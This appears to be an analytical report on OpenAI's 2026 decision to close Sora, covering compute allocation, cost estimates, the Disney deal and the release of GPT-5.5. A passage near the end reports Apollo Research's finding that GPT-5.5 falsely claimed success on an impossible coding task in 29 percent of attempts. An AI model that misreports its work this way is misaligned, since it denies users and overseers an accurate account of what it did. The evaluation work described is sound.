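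Chen said that OpenAI used more of its research compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small fraction of research and development spending. Most of the rest pays for experiments, including smaller trial runs that reduce the risk of a large run failing.

Inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests, has taken a growing share of OpenAI's computing spending. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference, so research and development received nearly 70 percent. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (9 September 2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, or about $8 billion on each half.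 If these figures are right, inference spending more than quadrupled in a year while research and development spending doubled. The figures are rough, stop at the end of 2025, and do not separate Sora from ChatGPT.

### What happens when pretraining ends

A large pretraining run uses one block of tightly connected chips from start to finish, then frees them all. The end of Spud's run did not necessarily leave OpenAI with spare capacity, because a finished base model soon creates more work, and other researchers want the same cluster for their experiments and for the next base model.

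Brockman told Kantrowitz that post-training comes next, and then OpenAI serves the model to the public. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to generate many attempts at each practice problem, and after the release it has to handle customers' requests. Each reply takes more computing if the new model is larger than the old one, and people give it longer jobs if it is also more reliable.

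Brockman said OpenAI had learned over the previous two years to stop making base models as big as it could, because it must run them repeatedly in reinforcement learning and in products. Instead, it looks for the best combination of intelligence and running cost. He thinks larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile because a better base model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes in the later stages.

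Sora's chips could have been useful at this point because generating video clips and practice attempts both require less closely connected processors than pretraining does. Brockman said that Spud was "just one step along the way" and that OpenAI would do more of every stage for later models. He said the "pain" of dividing up compute inside the company was increasing.

### Brockman's two priorities

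Brockman rejected Kantrowitz's suggestion that OpenAI had been winning with consumers and was now turning to business. He said OpenAI had ranked the possible uses of its technology and put two at the top: a personal assistant that knows its user's goals, and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. Creative expression and entertainment, which he also counted as consumer uses, ranked lower.

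It is hard to test whether OpenAI had "enough", because an assistant for a billion people can use almost any number of chips. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* in June, Brockman estimated that 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, while ChatGPT had about a billion users, most of whom did not yet have that kind of tool. If a tenth of them adopted it, the number of agent users would rise five- to tenfold, which makes his forecast of a shortage plausible. But the same forecast would justify closing almost anything outside the top two, and OpenAI kept image generation, which is also a creative tool that uses GPUs.

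Brockman gave a technical explanation for the difference. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from GPT. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, where each invention opens the way to others. He said that maintaining two branches was very hard with limited compute, and that OpenAI had to put its main effort into GPT.

### How Sora's models differ from GPT

GPT models are autoregressive, meaning they produce an answer one token at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. Sora's models use diffusion. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, who helped invent the version of diffusion that most video generators now use, explained the process in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Developers add a lot of random noise to a real video and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new clip, the trained model starts with noise and removes it a little at a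 time until a video is left. The model works on the whole clip at once, which prevents the picture from getting worse toward the end, a common fault in earlier systems.

The model treats a video as many "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. In the standard design, every patch exchanges information with every other patch. This helps a person who walks behind a tree look the same when they come out, but it also makes long clips take a lot of computing. A clip twice as long has twice as many patches and four times as many pairs, and the model has to process the whole clip again each time it removes some noise. Developers can use shortcuts, but the basic design fits Heath's description of video generation as "extraordinarily GPU-intensive".

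The GPT and Sora models are both transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, but they learn different tasks from different data and need different software to run. When OpenAI pretrains a better GPT base model, it can use it for chat, coding and speech. To improve Sora, it has to pay for a separate training run and keep a separate group of specialists.

Many image generators also use diffusion, but ChatGPT's belongs to the GPT line. Brockman said that it was trained on different data from a text model but that "the core stack" was the same. OpenAI could therefore keep a very popular feature without supporting a second line of research.

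This explains the choice between images and video fairly well. It is less convincing as a reason to abandon the Sora branch, because Peebles's researchers kept working on world simulation for robots and OpenAI still had two branches to pay for. Brockman allowed for this when he said that pursuing both was hard "for these applications". OpenAI dropped the video products and probably no longer had to pay to keep their models competitive.

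The computing capacity needed to train future video models may have mattered as much as the chips already running the app. Peebles compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and said video needed another advance on the scale of GPT-4 before it would be useful to science. He also said he was amazed by what emerged each time his team put ten times more compute into the models. Another tenfold increase would have competed directly with GPT for training clusters.

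Peebles thought that video alone might be enough to build a general simulator of the world, so OpenAI was giving up an approach that some of its researchers took seriously. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes". He added that OpenAI had always had to choose a path to AGI and concentrate on it.

### Altman's comparison with GPT-3

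Altman explained the decision by pointing to OpenAI's history in an interview on the podcast *Mostly Human*, which Business Today (2026) covered on 3 April. He said OpenAI had realized a few times that something was working, or about to work, so well that it had to stop other projects. The first time was with GPT-3, when it gave up robotics and other projects from what he called "a whole portfolio of bets".

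According to TheWrap, he believed the same thing was about to happen with the next models and the agents they would power. He said OpenAI needed its compute and "product capacity" for "automated researchers and companies", by which he seems to have meant AI systems that could do a scientist's work or much of a company's. "It's always about compute," he said, but his account was also about people, since product capacity means designers and engineers, and he mentioned researchers alongside chips in the GPT-3 story.

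Altman also said that three or six months earlier he had not expected to be in this position, and the dates support his account. OpenAI made its agreement with Disney in December, and Heath noted that only seven weeks before the closure, Simo had praised Sora at length and hinted at bringing its video generation to ChatGPT.

The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker as evidence that the decision was right. Altman chose a case in which concentrating on one project had succeeded, and he did not describe any in which it had failed. Robotics was still a research project when OpenAI stopped it, whereas Sora had a public app and a major partner. OpenAI was also now sending Sora's researchers to work on robotics, the field it had given up for GPT-3. A project that loses its chips may still have been a good idea, as Altman acknowledged when he said that "a lot of good things get caught up" in such decisions.

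### Why new money did not solve the shortage

OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, less than four weeks after announcing a $110 billion funding round, which raises the question of why it could not rent enough chips to keep the app open.

In April, OpenAI told investors that its early spending on computing gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4 (Quartz, 2026). The memo to investors had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, whose author reviewed the memo. In it, OpenAI argued that having less capacity would limit Anthropic's products. OpenAI had closed one of its own products two weeks earlier because its computing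 capacity was limited.

The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI had about a third more capacity than Anthropic but many times more users, most of whom paid nothing. OpenAI was also writing to investors ahead of a planned stock market listing, so it had reason to emphasize its lead.

OpenAI moved capacity between projects partly because adding new capacity takes time. In early 2025, CoreWeave needed about three months to install delivered hardware and put it to work, though only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those times assume that a building with power is ready, and new sites take much longer. One under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, should hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate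 New Mexico*. That is about three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

Renting existing machines would have been faster, but few were available. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), published on 30 April, an interviewer from the investment firm Sequoia Capital told Brockman that Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, had said GPU availability in 2026 "rounds to zero". Asked whether OpenAI had enough compute, Brockman said no. In its May article, Epoch AI put the year's rise in hourly GPU prices at about 30 percent and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes.

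OpenAI was nevertheless expanding quickly. Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The table shows its capacity at the end of 2025 and the main forecasts published in spring 2026.

| Date | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW, or about 1.7 million H100 equivalents | OpenAI's figure; conversion by Epoch AI, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million |
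| End of 2026 | 5 to 6 GW | Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May 2026 |
| 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | OpenAI's internal forecast |
| 2030 | 30 GW | OpenAI's plan, as described to investors in April 2026 |

If capacity grew steadily toward the 2026 forecast, OpenAI had about 2.5 gigawatts when it closed Sora and was adding roughly 9 percent a month. Closing a product that used 5 percent of its chips would have freed less capacity than one month's growth added. But new data centers open in large blocks, so OpenAI may have added much less than that average in spring 2026. Even so, construction delays alone are not a strong reason to close a product permanently, since OpenAI could have restricted Sora for a few months and expanded it again later.

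Demand is a better explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on 1 June, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI kept looking for more capacity. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the largest such deal. In November, TensorWave, a cloud company, agreed to supply 457 megawatts over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

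OpenAI also had less money available than the size of the funding round suggests. Amazon had made $35 billion of its share conditional, and OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on servers in the coming years. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, doubted that revenue was growing fast enough to support those plans, according to an account of The Information's reporting in Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026).

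Describing OpenAI's business, Brockman told the Sequoia audience, "We buy, rent, build compute, and we resell it at a margin." On that view, OpenAI would have had reason to rent more chips for a product that earned a good return on them, even at higher prices. Sora may have lost its computing capacity both because chips were scarce and because it earned too little from the ones it used. Altman and Brockman both praised Sora and talked mostly about scarcity, which reflected less badly on the product.

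## The projects that lost capacity

In the reported parts of his March memo, Altman closed only one project, Sora, to free up computing capacity. OpenAI dropped, merged or scaled back several others in the same months, but in most cases the evidence points to reasons other than a shortage of chips.

### What OpenAI closed and what it kept

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and shut it down, along with the Sora website, on 26 April 2026. The API was to run until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Some of Sora's chips had to keep serving API customers through the summer, so the chips became available in stages. Users could export their videos and spend leftover Sora credits on Codex.

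OpenAI also cancelled unreleased video products. The fullest account is *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, by the Wall Street Journal reporters Jin and Toonkel (2026). They found that the Sora team was about to start training a new model for ChatGPT's planned video features when OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the training. The Decoder's summary of the article, *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, refers to cancelled "training runs" for new video models, but Jin and Toonkel describe only one. OpenAI had also begun testing a version of Sora for large companies and was weeks away from being able to license it to Hollywood studios.

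The research behind Sora continued, with robotics as its main aim. Sora belonged to a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, which worked separately from the group that built ChatGPT's language models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), had already described simulating the world as the team's focus since February 2024 and called systems that do this critical for training AI that understands the physical world.

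OpenAI does not seem to have resumed releasing video models. The releases it listed for late September to early November 2026 include several GPT models and an image generator that can make GIFs, but no successor to Sora 2.

### What became of the Sora team

Bill Peebles had welcomed the new direction on the day of the memo, but on 17 April, nine days before the app went offline, he announced that he was leaving OpenAI. The Verge's Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI’s former Sora boss is leaving* that Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's work on AI for science, was leaving too.

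Peebles's farewell message criticized the policy that had ended his product. He wrote that it is easy to fall into the trap of focusing only on the most important thing, but that a research laboratory can develop in the long run only if it keeps its exploration varied. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 quoted the message in an overview of departures from OpenAI, *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). The argument is serious, although Peebles had an obvious interest in making it. OpenAI's leaders justified the cuts by recalling how they had concentrated on GPT-3, which had itself started as one bet among many.

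By September Peebles was working on video again. He and Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks Animation, were starting a company to train its own video models and win over filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. The third founder was Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox.

In October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let this company take over Sora, adapt it and sell it as a tool or service for professional filmmakers. OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the startup could run and change the model without OpenAI's help. Neither side had commented publicly by 13 October, according to a Chinese account of the report, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活*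 (2026).

If the startup found its own GPUs, OpenAI could profit from Sora without giving up any capacity. The talks suggest OpenAI still thought its video technology had value, at least to a company that did not have to choose between video and ChatGPT. The startup planned to sell to professionals, so the talks do not show that the free app could have become a good business.

### Users and revenue

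Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week of its launch, although people needed an invitation to use it. Jin and Toonkel cite figures from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb showing that the number of users worldwide peaked at roughly a million soon afterward and later fell below 500,000. They do not say over what period Similarweb counted users, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the figures as daily users.

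Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated that the app had about 5 million monthly users (Asplund, 2026, *Why Sora failed*). That figure and a daily count of under half a million can both be right, because many people open an app only a few times a month. Asplund also estimated that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. The app had left the App Store's top 100 by January.

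The best-known revenue figure comes from Appfigures, which estimates app sales. It put Sora's in-app purchases at about $2.1 million over the app's life, according to an Implicator AI article that Parekh quotes. That is about $12,000 a day over the roughly 175 days between the launch and the memo. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) gives $1.4 million, without a source.

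Neither figure covers everything Sora earned. Developers paid separately for the API, and ChatGPT subscribers could make Sora videos as part of plans costing $20 or $200 a month. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, subscriptions brought in most of Sora's revenue. But it is hard to say how much of a subscription to credit to Sora, because many subscribers would have paid for ChatGPT anyway.

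Jin and Toonkel reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, citing one person familiar with the matter. They did not explain how that person arrived at the figure. It could include only the cost of the chips that generated the videos, or also the cost of staff and of training new models.

### Where the $15 million figure came from

Many accounts of the closure use a much higher figure, $15 million a day. Forbes made that estimate in the autumn of 2025, when Sora was new and open only to invited users. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported at the time that Sora "could already be costing" OpenAI that much, or about $5 billion a year. The estimate relied partly on Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, who told Forbes that a ten-second clip might cost $1.30 to make. It also relied on guesses about chip prices, efficiency and the number of videos, and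 Futurism warned that it could not judge the estimate's accuracy.

Other writers repeated the number without these cautions. The article that Parekh quotes calls the Forbes figure "industry estimates". PetaPixel wrote two days after the memo that the app "cost $15 million a day to run". Asplund wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was "burning" that amount, and gave the same $1.30 per clip. None of them cites new data, so their agreement doesn't make the original estimate more reliable.

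Peebles gave the estimate some indirect support when he wrote on 30 October 2025 that Sora's "economics are currently completely unsustainable". This confirms that OpenAI was losing money on the videos, but not how much.

### How many GPUs Sora needed

A rough calculation shows which daily figure fits March 2026 better. Asplund estimated that a ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of GPU time. Users did not wait that long, because several GPUs can work on one clip at once. For example, eight GPUs working for five minutes use 40 minutes of GPU time.

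If those 40 minutes cost $1.30, one GPU costs $1.95 an hour, or $46.80 a day. Dividing each daily cost estimate by $1.30 gives the number of clips, and dividing it by $46.80 gives the number of GPUs.

| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips per day | about 770,000 | about 11.5 million |
| GPUs running nonstop | about 21,000 | about 320,000 |
| Clips per user per day, with 1 million daily users | 0.8 | 11.5 |
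| Clips per user per day, with 500,000 daily users | 1.5 | 23 |
| Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | about 1 percent | about 19 percent |

The calculation assumes that the whole amount pays for generating clips, that every clip lasts ten seconds, and that the Similarweb figures count daily users. The last row also treats each GPU as equal to an Nvidia H100 and uses Epoch AI's central estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The $1 million is a loss, so the full cost also includes Sora's revenue, but in-app purchases would have added only about 1 percent.

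OpenAI's limits on free use make a cost of $15 million a day very unlikely by March. Users of the app could then make about five free ten-second videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If 500,000 people had used their full allowance, they would have made 2.5 million clips a day at a cost of about $3.3 million. Paying subscribers and API customers would have had to make the other 9 million clips needed to reach $15 million, and the reported revenue doesn't suggest business on that scale. Most people who open a video feed probably make far fewer clips than the limit allows, or none.

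The estimate was more plausible when Forbes made it. Futurism reported that in late October 2025 users could make 30 free videos a day and buy ten more for about $4. A million users could have made up to 30 million free clips a day, so an average of 11.5 each was possible, though it seems high. By March there were far fewer users and the free limit was much lower, which together cut the maximum number of free clips to a twelfth of what it had been. If actual use had fallen in the same proportion, $15 million a day would have dropped to $1.25 million, close to the Journal's figure. Use probably did not track the limits that closely, since most people never reached them, but the two estimates may describe different months rather than contradict each other.

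OpenAI's reported inference spending in 2025 also suggests that the figure of $15 million a day for Sora is too high. The total was about $8 billion, or about $22 million on an average day. Sora would have taken about two thirds of that, leaving a third for ChatGPT and everything else. OpenAI was spending more than the average by the end of the year, but a share anywhere near two thirds is hard to believe for an app with about a million users.

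The $1 million figure is therefore a much better guide to March 2026, although it comes from one unnamed person. The estimate of 21,000 GPUs is less certain, because it assumes that a GPU-hour cost OpenAI $1.95. At $3, the same money would have paid for about 14,000. If clips were cheaper to generate, the same bill would cover more videos but the same number of GPUs. OpenAI would also have needed more GPUs than the average at busy hours.

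### Why closing a small product could still matter

If Sora's clips used only about 1 percent of OpenAI's chips, closing the app freed less capacity than the company adds in an average week. Yet Jin and Toonkel wrote that Sora was using "far too many" of OpenAI's chips. An internal dashboard shows OpenAI's researchers how the company divides its GPUs between groups, and some were surprised by how many the Sora team had.

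Training could explain much of the difference. The researchers looked at the whole team's allocation, which would have included experiments and preparations for the next model as well as customers' clips. Jin and Toonkel reported that video models are far more expensive to create than language models, and Sora needed a new one to remain competitive. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora's best version, Sora 2 Pro, ranked only 19th among video generators in a list by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

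OpenAI also avoided the cost of offering video to every ChatGPT user. If 1 percent of the chatbot's 900 million weekly users had each made one ten-second clip a day, those 9 million clips would have cost $11.7 million a day and kept 250,000 GPUs busy, at the rates used above. This is only an illustration, and OpenAI could have restricted video to paying customers. But it shows how a product that used about 1 percent of the company's chips could have become one of its largest uses of them if the original plan had gone ahead.

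OpenAI therefore probably gained only a modest amount of capacity that it could use at once, and benefited mostly from training and inference that it would no longer have to provide. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* states that OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processors to Spud before it announced the closure. But Jin and Toonkel, whose reporting the article draws on, wrote only that OpenAI needed to free capacity for the coding and business products that would run on Spud. The app also stayed online for a month after the announcement, so OpenAI cannot have moved all of Sora's processors beforehand.

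OpenAI may have had reasons besides compute for closing Sora. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI plot twist*, a Fortune newsletter, suggested that the company might also have tired of the legal and reputational risks of a video app, such as deepfakes and copyright claims. It had already had to remove Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after his estate complained. Before the launch, some employees had objected that an app designed to keep people scrolling would hurt OpenAI's brand, and others had worried about safety. But Field noted in The Verge that OpenAI published a post on using Sora safely one day before it announced the closure. This timing suggests that safety did not drive the decision. Sam Gregory of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, complained to Field that such products change only for business reasons and not because of the harm they do.

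### The end of the Disney deal

When OpenAI closed Sora, it also lost a three-year deal with Disney, announced in December 2025. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos, including Homer Simpson and Darth Vader. Its streaming service, Disney+, would show a selection of the videos. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors in February that the first videos would appear there soon.

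Disney was going to be a large customer as well. A person familiar with the agreement told TheWrap that Disney had agreed to build products with OpenAI's API and give ChatGPT to its employees. Disney also expected to start using the business version of Sora as early as that spring for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects.

Accounts of how Disney learned about the closure seem to conflict. Altman said he had warned Iger and Josh D'Amaro, Iger's successor as chief executive, in advance, and recalled that D'Amaro's first words were "I get it". TheWrap places the warning "prior to the decision", but does not quote Altman on the timing. Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI announced it, and were shocked. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* cites reports that the two companies' teams met about a joint project on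 Monday 23 March, and that Disney's team heard half an hour after the meeting that Sora was closing.

All three accounts could be true, because they concern different people. Altman may have told the two chief executives in confidence, the joint project's staff may have heard on Monday, and other executives may not have known until Tuesday. If so, Disney's leaders had some warning, but most of the people working on the deal had almost none. But Altman is the only source for his warning, and he described it after the press had reported Disney's surprise. It is unclear whether he called days ahead or on the same morning.

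Disney never invested the $1 billion. It said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation. At the end of March, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant" and reported that Disney was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen companies. A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI was "working hard with them" to find another way to collaborate. TheWrap's source said only that the companies were reevaluating the API and ChatGPT parts of the deal.

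OpenAI could easily manage without the investment, which was less than 1 percent of the $122 billion it raised in the round that closed that month. The lost business was more awkward, because OpenAI was giving up Sora partly to win more corporate customers, and the decision put a contract with one of the world's best-known companies at risk.

### The adult mode

OpenAI shelved another consumer project in the same week, an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. According to Parekh, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put it off indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns about sexual AI content. Oreskovic noted that a jury that week ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about harm to teenagers. The verdict may have added to the concerns at OpenAI.

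The reported reasons for dropping the adult mode do not include computing capacity, though lists of OpenAI's cuts often put it beside Sora. The mode would have used some capacity, but a written reply takes far less computing than a video, and OpenAI was trying to get people to use ChatGPT more. The analyst Asplund linked the two projects in another way, arguing that without an adult mode OpenAI lost its main route to making money from sexual video. There is no sign that OpenAI had planned to offer such videos.

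### Projects that OpenAI merged or was only expected to cut

The remaining projects on such lists had very different fates. The table covers those that OpenAI changed or that journalists named as likely cuts.

| Project | What happened | Evidence that OpenAI cut it to free compute |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas browser | OpenAI decided to combine it with ChatGPT and Codex | None; Simo's stated reason was too many separate apps |
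| OpenAI for Science and its app, Prism | The team joined Codex in April, and Prism stopped being a separate product | None |
| Consumer hardware | Altman denied that it was in danger; a later account lists it as scaled back | None |
| ChatGPT Health | Continued under an executive Simo had hired | None; only a guess in the press |
| Robotics | Gained the Sora researchers | None; it was a beneficiary |
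| Pulse, and agents for health and shopping | Reportedly postponed in December 2025 | Weak; part of an earlier effort to improve ChatGPT |

Atlas lost its place as a separate priority, but moving it into a combined program saves engineers' time more than GPUs, because the browser sends its AI requests to the same models as ChatGPT. 智东西 includes it among the projects Simo scaled back to save money.

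OpenAI for Science had about ten people when it joined Codex. Prism, the team's application for scientific research, lost its independence, but 智东西's account of the merger does not mention a cut in computing capacity. A team that small could still have used many GPUs, because one researcher can start a very large experiment.

The evidence on hardware is harder to reconcile. 智东西 reported in July that devices were on Simo's list of side quests, and suggested that this may have led Joanne Jang to leave. Jang ran OpenAI Labs, a group that explored new ways of using AI, including devices. Altman's denial in March may still have been right about the main device, because OpenAI could have kept it and dropped more speculative work around it. Either way, designing a device uses few of the data center chips that Sora and Spud needed.

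OpenAI also put off some of the data centers that were supposed to relieve the shortage. It shelved an expansion of its Texas site and a planned site in Britain because money was hard to raise, according to 智东西. The delays reduced OpenAI's future supply of chips, unlike the closure of Sora, which reduced its demand for them. Three leaders of the data center program left for Meta in April.

Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares a personal daily briefing, appears on some lists of projects that lost capacity because of the "code red" of December 2025. Press accounts of Altman's message that month said he was postponing Pulse and agents for health and shopping to improve ChatGPT. He reportedly postponed advertising too, but OpenAI was running ads in ChatGPT by March, so a postponement in December did not mean that a project was over. None of the detailed accounts of the March memo mentions Pulse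 or the health agents.

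## What the capacity was used for: Spud, GPT-5.5 and the combined app

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, thirty days after Altman's memo. Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got it that day, and developers could use it through the API a day later. The Sora app stayed online for three more days after the release.

### From base model to product

Brockman told Kantrowitz at the start of April that he thought of Spud as "a new base, as a new pretrain", with perhaps two years of research behind it. He had spent most of the previous 18 months on the GPU infrastructure and software for training runs of this size. OpenAI can use the same base for several releases by continuing to improve the later stages of training.

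He expected Spud to solve harder problems and need less explanation from users. He also predicted that some people would notice little difference, since existing models were already clever enough for many everyday requests.

Some customers tried Spud before its release. According to The Decoder, Denise Dresser, who was responsible for selling the model as OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in an April memo that these customers' early feedback suggested stronger reasoning and more reliable results. She also wrote that Spud would make all the core products "significantly better".

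Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identified Spud as GPT-5.5 in its headline. On the day of the release, Kantrowitz asked Brockman directly whether the two were the same model, in Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026), and Brockman answered "Yes".

Before that answer became known, there were two good reasons to doubt that GPT-5.5 was Spud. If pretraining had ended around 24 March, OpenAI had only a month for reinforcement learning, safety testing and customer trials. The price also looked low for a giant new model. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, close to Anthropic's $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and far below the $25 and $125 for Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. On this view, GPT-5.5 was a mid-sized model and Spud was a larger one that OpenAI was still training.

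Brockman's confirmation outweighs both arguments. The price suggests only that Spud was smaller than Mythos, which fits his earlier remark that OpenAI had stopped making base models as large as it could. The timing argument is stronger, but it is mostly evidence against the common reading of the March news. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had been testing GPT-5.5 for several weeks by 23 April, so a usable version must have existed by about the beginning of April. Pretraining had probably ended some time before Altman announced it.

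### Results against GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only six weeks after GPT-5.4. The table gives some of the scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), with those of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week earlier.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete complex jobs by typing commands to a computer | 75.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% |
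| Expert-SWE | Finish programming tasks that take people a median of 20 hours (OpenAI's internal test) | 68.5% | 73.1% | not tested |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix real problems in existing software | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate ordinary computer programs without help | 75.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| GDPval | Match or beat professionals on set tasks from 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% | 80.3% |
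| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 27.1% | 35.4% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.5 clearly improved more at command-line programming than at office work. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) noted that the GDPval score had barely moved. A model that already scores 83 percent has less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The share of losses on GDPval fell by about a ninth, while the share of failed tasks on Terminal-Bench fell by almost a third, from 24.9 to 17.3 percent.

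Opus 4.7 stayed well ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, though OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had found signs of memorization in some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.5 also trailed both Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on MCP Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools.

The Decoder reported a much larger gain in handling very long texts. On a test of finding several pieces of information hidden in documents of half a million to a million tokens, the score rose from 36.6 to 74.0 percent. This may matter more in practice than a few points on a programming test, because an agent that works for hours builds up a record that long. In mathematics, an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear. The proof checker Lean verified the proof.

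It is unclear how much of this came from the new base model. Kantrowitz suggested to Brockman that a lot of reinforcement learning on specific tasks explained the results. Brockman replied that OpenAI had improved every stage, and compared the model to a car, in which a better engine is wasted if the other parts are poor.

### Price and weaknesses

GPT-5.5's API price was double that of GPT-5.4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran all ten tests in its Intelligence Index on GPT-5.5 and found that it needed about 40 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The same work therefore cost about 20 percent more.

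Kantrowitz asked whether cheap AI was ending for customers, with OpenAI under pressure to prepare for a stock market listing. Brockman disagreed, saying that OpenAI had cut the price of any given level of intelligence every year, sometimes by a factor of 100, and that people kept finding uses for slightly better models. The price of last year's ability may fall while the newest model gets more expensive, so both can be true.

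GPT-5.5 led the index with 60 points, against 57 for both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, 57 percent, but it often gave wrong answers when it should have declined. Its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, was 86 percent, compared with 36 for Opus 4.7 and 50 for Gemini. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would get 57 right, give wrong answers to about 37, and decline or only partly answer the other six.

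Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the Bank of New York, had the opposite impression. After testing the model for some weeks, she praised its "really impressive hallucination resistance", as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. The bank may have been giving the model documents to work from, and a model can do well at that but badly on Artificial Analysis's test, which measures what it can recall unaided.

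GPT-5.5 also sometimes claims success when it has failed, a fault that is harder to excuse in an agent that works unsupervised. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task, and it falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites this result, adds that OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it monitored its own coding agents. The article also notes that people liked the model less than its test scores would suggest. On Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development four days after its release.

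### What Sora's processors could have contributed

No published figure links Sora's processors to any particular gain in GPT-5.5. The Sora app was still running when GPT-5.5 was released, so the chips that made its videos were at least partly in use throughout Spud's post-training. They could help mainly after that, by answering requests, which fits the literal meaning of The Information's phrase "to run Spud". OpenAI had also cancelled the training of a new video model, and any capacity it had set aside for that could have gone to Spud sooner.

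OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, in which 72 processors work together as one large machine, and both trained and ran the model on them. OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware Sora used. If it was older, Sora's machines could have helped GPT-5.5 only indirectly.

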